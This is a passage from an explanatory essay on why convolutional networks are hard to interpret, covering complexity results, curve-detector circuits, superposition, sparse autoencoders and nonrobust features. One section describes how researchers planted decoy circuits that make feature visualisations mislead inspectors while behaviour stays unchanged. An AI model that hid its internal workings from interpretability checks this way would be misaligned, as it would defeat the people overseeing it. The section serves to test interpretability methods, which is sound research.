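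For a linear model, or perceptron, a sufficient reason for a decision is easy to find. Suppose a model outputs yes when 5a + 2b + c − 4 is at least 0, and all three inputs are 1. Input a has the largest weight. With a fixed at 1, the sum is at least 1 even if b and c are both 0, so a alone is a sufficient reason. In general, a computer can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the output and add them in that order until they guarantee it.

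In a multilayer network this fails, because the effect of one input depends on the others. A computer has to search for a set of inputs that works whatever values the other inputs take. A black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ sets of pixels, or about 10²³⁶, and checking one set may mean considering an enormous number of ways to fill in the other pixels.

Barceló and colleagues compared the models using complexity classes, which group problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. A computer can solve a problem in P in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For problems in NP, a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes, but nobody knows a quick way to find one. coNP is the equivalent class for proofs that the answer is no, and #P consists of counting problems. In Σ₂ᵖ, even checking a proposed solution can be as hard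 as solving a coNP problem. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class. The decision diagrams in the table generalise decision trees.

| Question about a decision | Linear model | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs alter the answer? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
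| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

Networks are hard to explain because ReLUs can act as logic gates. If x and y are each 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT x, and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes x AND y. A network can therefore encode any logical puzzle, so a fast method for explaining every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly. This applies to CNNs too, since a fully connected network is equivalent to a CNN whose input is a single pixel with many channels.

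Depth also matters. The hardness results in the table already hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, so Barceló and colleagues compared shallow and deep networks on a finer scale of difficulty. Under a standard type of assumption about that scale, finding the smallest change that alters the answer is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided the networks' weights do not have too many digits.

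Researchers have since found no easy way around the problem. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) lists results showing that finding inputs that fix the answer with high probability, instead of certainty, is also intractable for neural networks and for large collections of decision trees.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about size. It studies neural additive models, in which a separate small network processes each input and the model adds up the results, so the inputs never interact. Earlier researchers had shown how to find the smallest sufficient reason for such a model with a number of checks that grows only linearly with the number of inputs. Each check determines whether an answer stays the same for every input within a given range.

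Refaeli and colleagues then let each small network take several inputs, giving a model of the form F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T), where every T is a small group of inputs. They proved that the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard even when group size is capped at a fixed number. This makes it as hard as the problem for unrestricted networks, and solving it may require exponentially many checks. An additive model remains manageable with any number of inputs, so the search becomes intractable because inputs interact.

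The search becomes manageable again if the groups overlap little. Refaeli and colleagues also offer a stricter kind of sufficient reason, which must hold even if an input takes different values in different groups at the same time. Such reasons are easier to find but can be larger than necessary. Neither approach suits an ordinary CNN well, because its filters cover overlapping patches of the image and later layers combine those patches into larger ones.

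Researchers meet the same obstacle when they look for a circuit, a part of a network that reproduces some of its behaviour on its own. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) show in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that a circuit can be "minimal" in several senses. In one toy example, removing any single part of a three-part circuit breaks it, but removing a particular pair leaves one part that still reproduces the behaviour.

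Weaker guarantees require far fewer checks. The number of checks needed to find a circuit with at least one essential part grows with the logarithm of the network's size, while the number needed to find one in which every part is essential can grow with the square. For VGG's 4,224 filters, this is the difference between about a dozen checks and several million, and each check may itself be an NP-hard problem. Guaranteeing the smallest possible circuit is harder still. Using small vision networks, Hadad and colleagues found that circuits chosen by testing sample images could stop matching the network after a very small change to the input.

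### Worst cases and trained networks

All these hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast for every network, unless widely held assumptions in computer science are false, but they do not show that any particular trained CNN is hard to explain. The proofs use networks built to encode logical puzzles, and nobody has shown that training on photographs produces anything similar. Software solves many large instances of NP-complete problems in practice, and Refaeli and colleagues note that programs for checking networks have improved rapidly. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work.

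The results also measure how much computation it takes to find an explanation, not how well a person can understand it. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which most people consider transparent. A computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a linear model with a million inputs, but that reason might contain 400,000 of them. Even a small set of pixels that guarantees the answer "cat" may look like meaningless dots to a person.

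Still, the proofs support what ARC found by hand. A computer can handle a long list of weights or a single nonlinear step, but it has difficulty when the effect of each input depends on many others. This is what Selbst and Barocas meant by rules that are interdependent as well as numerous.

### Why training is hard to follow

Size matters even less for the opacity of training. Søgaard argues that even a network with two weights would be training-opaque, because each weight depends on many examples and on their order. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, develop this idea by comparing training to complex natural systems such as the weather. They say both involve feedback and are sensitive to initial conditions and context.

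A formula that biologists use for population size, xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ), illustrates sensitivity to initial conditions. A starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.53 after ten steps, while 0.52 gives about 0.996. The formula has one variable and fits on one line, but nobody could guess its results without working through the steps.

For neural networks, Stein and Raidl discuss the method for choosing the random starting weights. In one experiment they cite, a network learned its task with one method but failed with another that differed in only one parameter. In another, the choice of method changed the error on new data by up to 12 percentage points. They admit that it is debatable whether such differences in method count as small. The experiments show that the choice of method matters, but they don't show the extreme sensitivity of the population formula.

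Feedback arises because the weights affect one another's changes. Each training step updates a weight by the rule wᵢ ← wᵢ − ε·∂L/∂wᵢ, where ε is here the step size and ∂L/∂wᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. This rate depends on the current values of all the other weights, whose next updates depend in turn on the new value of wᵢ. Researchers can calculate every step exactly but have no manageable formula for where a realistic network will end up, so they have to run experiments and generalise from the results.

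In experiments with CNNs, changing the order of the training examples substantially altered how fast the networks learned. In another study, researchers made an invisible change to a single training image, and the resulting network gave different answers for 16 of 30 test images. They designed the change to have a large effect, so ordinary variations in the data might matter less. But the result shows that looking at training images is not always enough to tell what a network will learn from them.

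Researchers cannot anticipate, even roughly, what a given choice will do when they train a network. Stein and Raidl conclude that this learning opacity is not caused by a lack of access, since people who train a network can record everything, whereas weather forecasters can never measure the atmosphere exactly. Some of the opacity may be permanent, because the properties that cause it are essential to how networks learn.

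Someone can study a finished network's individual decisions without knowing how it was trained. Søgaard points out that randomly chosen starting weights could, by an extraordinary coincidence, produce exactly the same network as a long course of training, and the two copies would be equally easy or hard to understand. The training history does matter for explaining why the network learned one pattern and not another.

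### Short descriptions of long calculations

A long calculation can have a short description. Finding the average brightness of a 12-megapixel photograph takes millions of additions, but the result is easy to understand. A CNN's billions of steps might likewise have a simple description. Wetzel and colleagues argue that a complex model can learn simple representations because training inherently tends towards them. They cite many examples from physics in which researchers extracted a recognisable quantity from a network.

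This is a good argument against judging the difficulty by the number of weights alone, but it doesn't show that every network has a short description. Physics may be a favourable case because its laws are often simple, and the difference between photographs of two breeds of dog may not be as simple. Compressing a network also helps less than it seems to. Søgaard notes that researchers can often remove 19 out of every 20 weights with little loss of performance, but a network with a million weights would still have 50,000.

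A short description must also be true of the network it describes. Using what they had learned from the 432-weight network, ARC's researchers built one by hand that solves the same task with 99% accuracy, and they can explain how it works. But they could not match most of the trained network's units to those in their own, so they had not explained how the trained network does the task. Søgaard sees a general trade-off here, as in summarising a novel, where a shorter summary leaves out more and risks misrepresenting the book.

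Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, thinks this search for mechanisms is misdirected. People build software for a purpose, and those who put it to use have decided it is good enough. Outsiders can ask them what the system is for, which alternatives they rejected and how they know it works, and can also study its inputs, outputs and effects. Aircraft contain very complex systems, but their makers give firm guarantees of safety. In Kroll's view, people who use a system they cannot justify have chosen inscrutability, and he calls this malpractice.

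Kroll is right that complexity does not excuse anyone from testing. A hospital can measure how often a CNN misses tumours, and in which patients, without understanding its filters. But such tests reveal a bad rule, such as looking for beds when asked about drapes, only if they include cases where the rule fails. Kroll accepts that audits may not uncover how a system works, and he recommends checking systems against the real world, which for a CNN would mean testing it on images from new places. Even good tests measure performance over many cases, so they would not explain to a patient why the network flagged one particular scan.

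## Can the network be taken apart into understandable pieces?

ARC's researchers tried to account for everything a tiny network did and got stuck at 432 weights. Other researchers take one small part of a large CNN, work out what it detects and how, and move on to the next. If this worked for every part, a person could read a decision as a short series of steps instead of following billions of multiplications. For example, edges form curves, curves form a wheel, and the wheel counts towards "car."

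In the best-known attempt, researchers at the AI company OpenAI studied InceptionV1, a CNN that Google researchers published in 2014 and trained on ImageNet. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed describing the network in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the image that the network detects, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. The researchers looked for features mainly in single neurons, where a neuron means one filter together with its feature map. A neuron fires wherever its map contains a positive number.

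### Finding out what a neuron detects

The group's most thorough study examined ten neurons in an early layer called 3b. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curve Detectors* that each one responds to curved lines and edges in a particular orientation, and that together they cover all orientations. Nobody had trained the network to detect curves. The researchers ran their most laborious tests on one neuron, 3b:379.

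Researchers studying curve neurons used feature visualisation, which produces an image that makes a neuron respond as strongly as possible. The method starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the neuron's response, while keeping the network's weights fixed. Attackers use much the same method to find adversarial perturbations. For the curve neurons, the result was always a curve, even when the researchers set the method to favour different kinds of image.

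Such extreme images may not be typical, so they also examined the neuron's responses to patches of ImageNet photographs. It fired on only 11% of them. Curves like the one in the visualisation produced the strongest responses, and curves that were too flat or slightly turned produced weaker ones. Curves turned by more than 45 degrees gave the most negative sums, which the ReLU set to zero.

Many of the strongest patches showed clocks, so the neuron might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers traced its responses back one layer. Before the ReLU, a neuron's value is a weighted sum, so multiplying each earlier neuron's output by its weight gives the earlier neuron's exact contribution. Pictures of these contributions showed curves rather than clocks.

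Cammarata also sorted more than 800 patches by hand without seeing the neuron's responses. The labels agreed well with the strong responses, but strong responses are rare, and many weak ones came from patches in which Cammarata had seen no curve. Patches labelled as clear or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total response. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, and their pictures of what contributed to the response did show faint curves that Cammarata had missed. These pictures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they combine feature visualisation with the neuron's own weights, which tends to produce curves for this neuron whatever the patch contains.

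In a cleaner test, simple drawn curves produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average, and colour and brightness made little difference. When the researchers rotated photographs of curves, one neuron's response faded as the next one's grew. One weakness was that barely visible changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature could shift a response by several standard deviations.

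### Reading and rewriting the weights

The layer before 3b contains simpler curve detectors. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each of them to each curve neuron in 3b. If the two neurons respond most strongly to curves of similar orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. The 3b neuron's weighted sum is therefore large when short pieces of curve lie along a longer one. If the earlier neuron responds most strongly to the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative, so pieces with that orientation reduce the sum.

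Olah and colleagues obtained these grids by multiplying the weights of two successive steps, which ignores a ReLU between them. They also left many smaller weights unexplained.

Anyone who understands how a network's neurons work should be able to rebuild them. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this for neurons that detect curves. One of them set about 50,000 weights without looking at the original network, according to a summary by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah in the Alignment Newsletter. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, says that a small program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. The early layers detect edges, the next combine edges into lines and small curves, and the last combines those into full curves. The rebuilt neurons responded to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations much as the trained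 ones did, but they handled colours and textures less well.

A small program was enough because many of the neurons are rotated copies of one another. Shah estimates that this symmetry reduces how much there is to understand by a factor of about 50.

The match was much closer than for ARC's hand-built network, although this circuit has more than 100 times as many weights. Regularity seems to matter more than the number of weights, and it helped that curves were already a familiar concept.

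### How much of the network this covered

The researchers expected to spend a week on ten neurons, about 0.1% of the roughly 10,000 in InceptionV1, but spent months. They say people can usually grasp a neuron's main function at a glance. Olah reported in 2020 that, by a looser standard, the group understood about 3,000 neurons "quite well," including about 80% of the 1,056 in the first five layers. By these figures, the group understood only about a quarter of the neurons in the deeper layers, where the network assembles whole objects.

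One of the deeper circuits that researchers worked out spans four layers and has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. Each pathway suppresses the other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. When the researchers removed a neuron that detects right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. This shows that the neuron affects the network's decisions and doesn't only fire when such animals appear.

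Neurons that respond to something recognizable, such as cats, aren't necessarily the most important ones. DeepMind (2018) found that deleting these neurons from trained networks affected the output no more than deleting neurons whose responses are hard to interpret.

Software can find the connections that matter for a class without anyone knowing what they do. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* applies this idea to AlexNet, the CNN that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. For a typical class, a circuit with 5% of the connections kept 85% of the score on a test of how well it could replace the full network. This leaves far fewer connections to examine, but people still have to interpret them.

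### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Many neurons in the deeper layers seemed to have no single meaning. Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues saw whiskers, fur and shiny car fronts in its visualisations and concluded that it was not responding to anything these had in common. They call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relationships.

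They attributed such neurons to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Their main example was a neuron in layer 4c that detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, they found no neuron devoted to cars, and the car signal was spread over neurons that mainly detected dogs.

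For example, suppose a layer has four neurons, A, B, C and D, and each feature activates a different pair. There are six pairs, so the four neurons can represent six features, and each neuron responds to three of them. If cats activate A and B, a neuron in the next layer can detect cats by computing ReLU(A + B − 1). The output is 1 when A and B are 1 and the others are 0, but it is 0 when a different feature activates B and C instead.

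The scheme fails when features occur together. A cat activates neurons A and B, and a car activates C and D. If a picture contains both, all four neurons are active and the next layer detects all six features. Superposition is therefore useful only for features that are usually absent.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write the activity of a layer as h = Σ aᵢfᵢ + b, where fᵢ is the direction (pattern of activity) that represents feature i, and aᵢ is the feature's strength. When feature i is active, it interferes with feature j, which seems to be active by the amount aᵢ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩. The term ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩ measures how much the two directions overlap, and is zero only if they are at right angles. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Gorton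 and Lewis suggest that this interference helps cause adversarial examples.

### Recovering the features with a sparse autoencoder

If a network does spread its features over many neurons, researchers have to find the right combinations before they can interpret anything. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this. It receives a layer's activity x and computes a longer list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ). From these it tries to rebuild the original activity as x̂ = W_d f + b_d. Each column dᵢ of W_d is the direction of one feature. The autoencoder learns its weights by minimising the loss

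L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to use few at a time. Researchers choose λ to set the balance between the two terms. Multiplying fᵢ by the length of dᵢ prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty simply by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Conerly, Templeton and colleagues developed the training recipe that later work on InceptionV1 adapted.

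In the four-neuron example, a cat produces the activity (1, 1, 0, 0). The autoencoder could rebuild this from two features of length 1, one for neuron A and one for neuron B, each with strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature of length 1 that points along both neurons needs a strength of only √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both options rebuild the activity perfectly, so training favours the single cat feature because its penalty is lower. The loss doesn't measure whether a feature is meaningful, so people still have to look at what activates each feature and judge whether it makes sense.

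Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on InceptionV1's first five layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. The ten curve neurons in layer 3b leave gaps at some orientations, and the autoencoder found curve features that filled several of these gaps. It also split one neuron, which nobody had been able to categorise, into detectors for colour contrast and for changes in brightness in various directions.

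Gorton also studied a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder broke it down into a detector for each orientation and a third feature that still responded to both. When Gorton increased λ, the third feature became weaker and the other two became stronger. This fits the idea that the neuron combines two separate features, but the features found also depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic survey.

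Gorton and Lewis later trained autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer CNN, that had undergone different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, although nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network. Common measures of autoencoder quality can also look good even for a network with random weights, so a good score is limited evidence of learned features.

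### The case for single neurons

Cammarata, who helped find the example of the car and the dogs, has since rejected it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, found nothing in later layers that recovers the supposed car pattern from the dog neurons. Cammarata instead blames design flaws that made the network's deep layers hard to train, and weak tools for studying those layers.

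To test this, Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements but the same size and training data. In the last layer before the class scores, almost none of the original network's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the improved version. Cammarata repeated this with networks that varied 300-fold in size. Neurons in the smaller networks represented broader categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things.

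These results show that a CNN can do the same task with few polysemantic neurons, but not what the neurons in the original network were doing. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both. In 2020, Olah and colleagues, including Cammarata, had ruled out any common element, and a V shape doesn't obviously explain the neuron's response to cat legs. People may also find a common theme in almost any set of pictures, so the description could be plausible but not faithful.

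Most of the new evidence comes from language models. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles". In Qwen3-32B, a language model with downloadable weights, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, examines both what makes neurons in language models fire and what each one adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model fires in unrelated contexts, such as text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" each time. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

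Shone and Dunlap's finding doesn't transfer directly to image classifiers. They could express a neuron's contribution in words because a language model outputs words. A neuron in the middle of a CNN contributes to other feature maps, and only the final layer has labels that people can read. InceptionV1's neurons also have no negative poles, because the ReLU removes negative values. For image classifiers, the main evidence comes from Cammarata's retrained versions of InceptionV1. The general lesson, to study what a neuron contributes, still applies, and Olah and colleagues had already done this when they checked which later neurons relied on the curve detectors.

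A network whose neurons were all understandable would still not be simple, because a person would also have to understand how the neurons work together. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, that a language model's neurons are sparse and can be described concisely. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models needed for each word or part of a word to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about 20-fold.

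Researchers disagree about how much the new work changes. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding models towards work that helps with AI safety sooner.

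### Can people trust pictures of neurons?

Much of this research depends on feature visualisation. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone can make a network produce misleading visualisations without noticeably changing its behaviour. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from the artificial images produced by feature visualisation with 99.49% accuracy. The classifier's output controlled two gates. One passed on the neuron's normal response to photographs, and the other passed on a decoy's response to artificial images. The decoy responded most strongly to a pattern the researchers chose, such as the *Mona Lisa*. The network closed a gate by subtracting a huge number before a ReLU, which left zero. InceptionV1's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

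Their second method needed no classifier. Feature visualisation activates a neuron much more strongly than any photograph does, so they added filters that stay inactive until the response becomes extremely strong. All 512 neurons in one layer of ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualisations, although they responded differently to photographs and the network's accuracy hadn't changed.

Geirhos and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in the original InceptionV1, which contains no deliberate decoys. They visualised its class outputs and compared how the network processed the resulting images and real photographs. On their scale, 1 means that two images activate earlier layers as similarly as two photographs of the same class do, and 0 means no more similarly than photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, where the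 activations for a visualisation of "crocodile" resembled those for photographs of crocodiles no more than those for pictures of flowers or pizzas.

They also found that 156 channels in an unmodified ResNet-50 didn't fire for any ImageNet training photograph, while InceptionV1 had no such channels. Visualisations of the inactive ResNet-50 channels looked much like those of other channels, so a detailed picture doesn't prove that the network uses the pattern it shows. The researchers also proved that feature visualisation alone cannot reliably predict what a neuron will do without strong assumptions about the network.

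The curve study holds up fairly well against this criticism because it also used photographs, drawings, the weights and a reconstruction. The claim to understand 3,000 neurons is more open to it, since researchers spent only a few minutes on many of them and relied more on visualisations. Errors in describing one layer could also spread to the next, because researchers use those descriptions to interpret the next layer's weights.

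Another experiment from 2023 tested whether progress in computer vision had made neurons easier to understand. Volunteers saw images that activated a neuron strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. They gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 neurons in nine vision models, both CNNs and transformers. Neither larger models nor more training data helped, and none of the newer models was easier to understand than InceptionV1.

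This seems to conflict with Cammarata's finding that better designs produce clearer neurons, but the two results come from different tests. The volunteers predicted neurons' responses from a few images, while Cammarata judged neurons with better tools and far more experience. Giving volunteers the same task with the retrained networks would help show whether those neurons are clear to anyone else.

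### Features without names

*Network Dissection* (2017) measures how interpretable a neuron is by comparing its responses with a list of visual concepts that people have labelled. A neuron that detects something missing from the list will get a low score or the wrong name. For instance, one neuron in layer 3b of InceptionV1 correlates best with cats but appears to respond to whiskers that point left. A person looking at the images can correct that mistake because whiskers are familiar. A longer list won't help if nobody has a concept for what a neuron detects.

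People can sometimes form the missing concept. Olah and colleagues found neurons, which they called high-low frequency detectors, that respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. They hadn't expected this feature, but it turned out to help the network find the edges of objects, especially against out-of-focus backgrounds. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, the feature was unintuitive but not nonintuitive, since it made sense once explained.

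Other neurons have been harder to describe. Many in layer 3b respond to certain parts of animals' bodies but also to many other things, and don't correspond to a simple shape or a familiar object.

Even the curve detectors are not fully understood. Visualisations show that they respond more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The same effect appears in many other networks, including ones trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. *Curve Detectors* suggests that the lines might correspond to wheel spokes or clock markings, help to detect fur, or be a side effect of how the network builds curves from edges, but it does not clearly favour any of these explanations.

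## Do convolutional networks rely on patterns that people cannot see?

The researchers who studied InceptionV1 found most of its features by looking at pictures, a method that favours patterns people can see. Networks may also use patterns too faint for anyone to notice. Adversarial perturbations are one reason to suspect this, because they change a network's output without visibly changing the image. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that many perturbations work by reversing faint patterns that help predict the correct label.

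### Useful, robust and nonrobust features

Ilyas and colleagues define these patterns for the simplest kind of task, in which every image x has a label y of +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They rescale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and the average of its square is 1.

A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. Formally, it is ρ-useful, for some ρ greater than 0, if

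E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E means the average over all images. For example, a feature that equals the label for 95% of images and its opposite for the other 5% has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

A useful feature is robust if it still predicts the label after an attacker has changed every image in the most damaging way allowed. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ greater than 0, if

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

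where the minimum is over all permitted perturbations δ. If this average falls below zero, the feature is nonrobust: it predicts the label in ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong one.

The definitions relate to human vision only through the choice of perturbations, which are too small for people to notice. If such a change reverses a feature and people still see the same object, they can't have been relying much on that feature.

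### How thousands of weak clues add up

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple mathematical model to show how a classifier can be both accurate and fragile. Suppose each example consists of 3,000 numbers. Each number is 0.05 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it is only weakly correlated with the label.

The noise is 20 times as large as the lean, so the sign of a single number matches the label only 52% of the time. Averaging all 3,000 numbers leaves the lean at 0.05 but shrinks the noise to 1/√3,000, or about 0.018. The lean is then 2.7 times as large as the noise, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.7% of the time.

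An attacker who can change each number by 0.1 can push all of them away from the label. Their average is then centered 0.05 on the wrong side of zero, and its sign is wrong 99.7% of the time. Each change is a tenth the size of the noise already present, so it would be very hard to spot in any one number.

Tsipras and colleagues add one more input, which is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. The same attack barely affects it:

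| Feature | Accuracy without an attack | Usefulness | Usefulness after changes of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak input | 52% | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Average of 3,000 weak inputs | 99.7% | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| The reliable input | 95% | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies mainly on the average, because the average is more accurate, while adversarial training produces one that relies mainly on the reliable input. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier in this model can be highly accurate both with and without an attack. If its error rate without an attack is e, its accuracy under attack is at most 19e. A classifier that is right 99% of the time without an attack is therefore right at most 19% of the time under attack. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the distribution the data is drawn from.

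The rule based on the average is linear. It adds up 3,000 numbers and checks whether the total is positive, which a person could do by hand in about an hour. The rule is easy to follow but, in Selbst and Barocas's terms, nonintuitive, because nobody looking at the numbers could say why they all correlate with the label.

The average is more accurate when there are more inputs. With 100 weak inputs instead of 3,000, it would be right only 69% of the time. With VGG's 150,528 inputs, a lean of 0.008 in each would be enough for more than 99% accuracy. Averaging helps less in real images, because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together and so less of the noise cancels out.

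Tsipras and colleagues found a similar effect in linear classifiers trained on real images of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain level of correlation. Ordinary training on only the strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding the weakly correlated pixels back made it more accurate but less robust.

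### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

To find out whether photographs contain useful nonrobust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images in which those features were almost the only guide to the label. They took the following steps:

1. Train an ordinary CNN on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Choose a random target class for each training photograph, such as "ship" for a photograph of a cat.
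3. Perturb the photograph slightly until the CNN classifies it as the target class.
4. Replace the correct label with the target class, so that the cat is now labelled "ship".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

If spread evenly over an image, the perturbations would have changed each pixel value by only about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with random labels, from which it should be impossible to learn anything.

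The photographs came from two collections. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broader ones, such as dogs and insects. The table gives each new network's accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

| Training images and labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
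| Perturbed photographs, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, one fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new network had learned a great deal. It must have learned mainly from the perturbations, because visible features such as ears and hulls had almost no connection with the random labels. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first CNN, learning them wouldn't have helped the new network recognise unaltered ships. The perturbations therefore contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of ships and help to identify them.

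One objection is that the perturbations might also have added faint traces of visible features, such as a hull. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, which found that such traces could explain a small part of the accuracy.

The version with fixed targets answers this objection. If every cat in the training set is labeled "dog", for example, a network that learns from visible features will call cats dogs and do badly on the test. The new network still classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so it must have learned nonrobust features even though visible features also predicted its training labels.

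In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network correctly classified 85.4% of unaltered photographs and 48.2% of photographs under a weak attack. A network trained on the original photographs classified only 4.5% correctly under the same attack.

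These experiments don't measure how much an ordinary network's answer depends on nonrobust features. They also don't show that every adversarial perturbation uses such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) attributes some perturbations to blind spots in one particular network, and Gorton and Lewis emphasise superposition.

A faithful explanation of a network that relies on nonrobust features can still be useful to people. For example, it could list a cat's ears as contributing to the answer, along with a pattern that nobody can describe. An explanation that listed only the ears would leave out part of the evidence. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that nobody can expect explanations of such networks to be both faithful and meaningful to people, which is too strong if it means that a faithful explanation can't be useful at all.

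### Medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the experiment with random targets on five collections of medical images, including X-rays, tissue slides and CT scans. They trained CNNs on images of 32 × 32 pixels and let the perturbations change each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

In all five collections, the networks trained only on nonrobust features scored well above chance on ordinary images. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue slides, the network scored 59%, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, it scored 82%, compared with 50%. A specialist looking at the training images would have seen only ordinary scans with the wrong labels.

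Mouton and colleagues then used adversarial training to discourage networks from relying on these features. They tested the results on ordinary images and on images altered by blurring, noise, changes in contrast and similar damage:

| Collection and training | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, ordinary training | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| PathMNIST, adversarial training | 76.1% | 45.8% |
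| OctMNIST (retinal scans), ordinary training | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial training | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training lowered performance on ordinary images by 2 to 12 percentage points across the five collections. It raised performance on altered images by 8 to 33 points in most collections, although PneumoniaMNIST was an exception. Nonrobust features seem to help a network on images like those it trained on and to hurt it when image quality changes.

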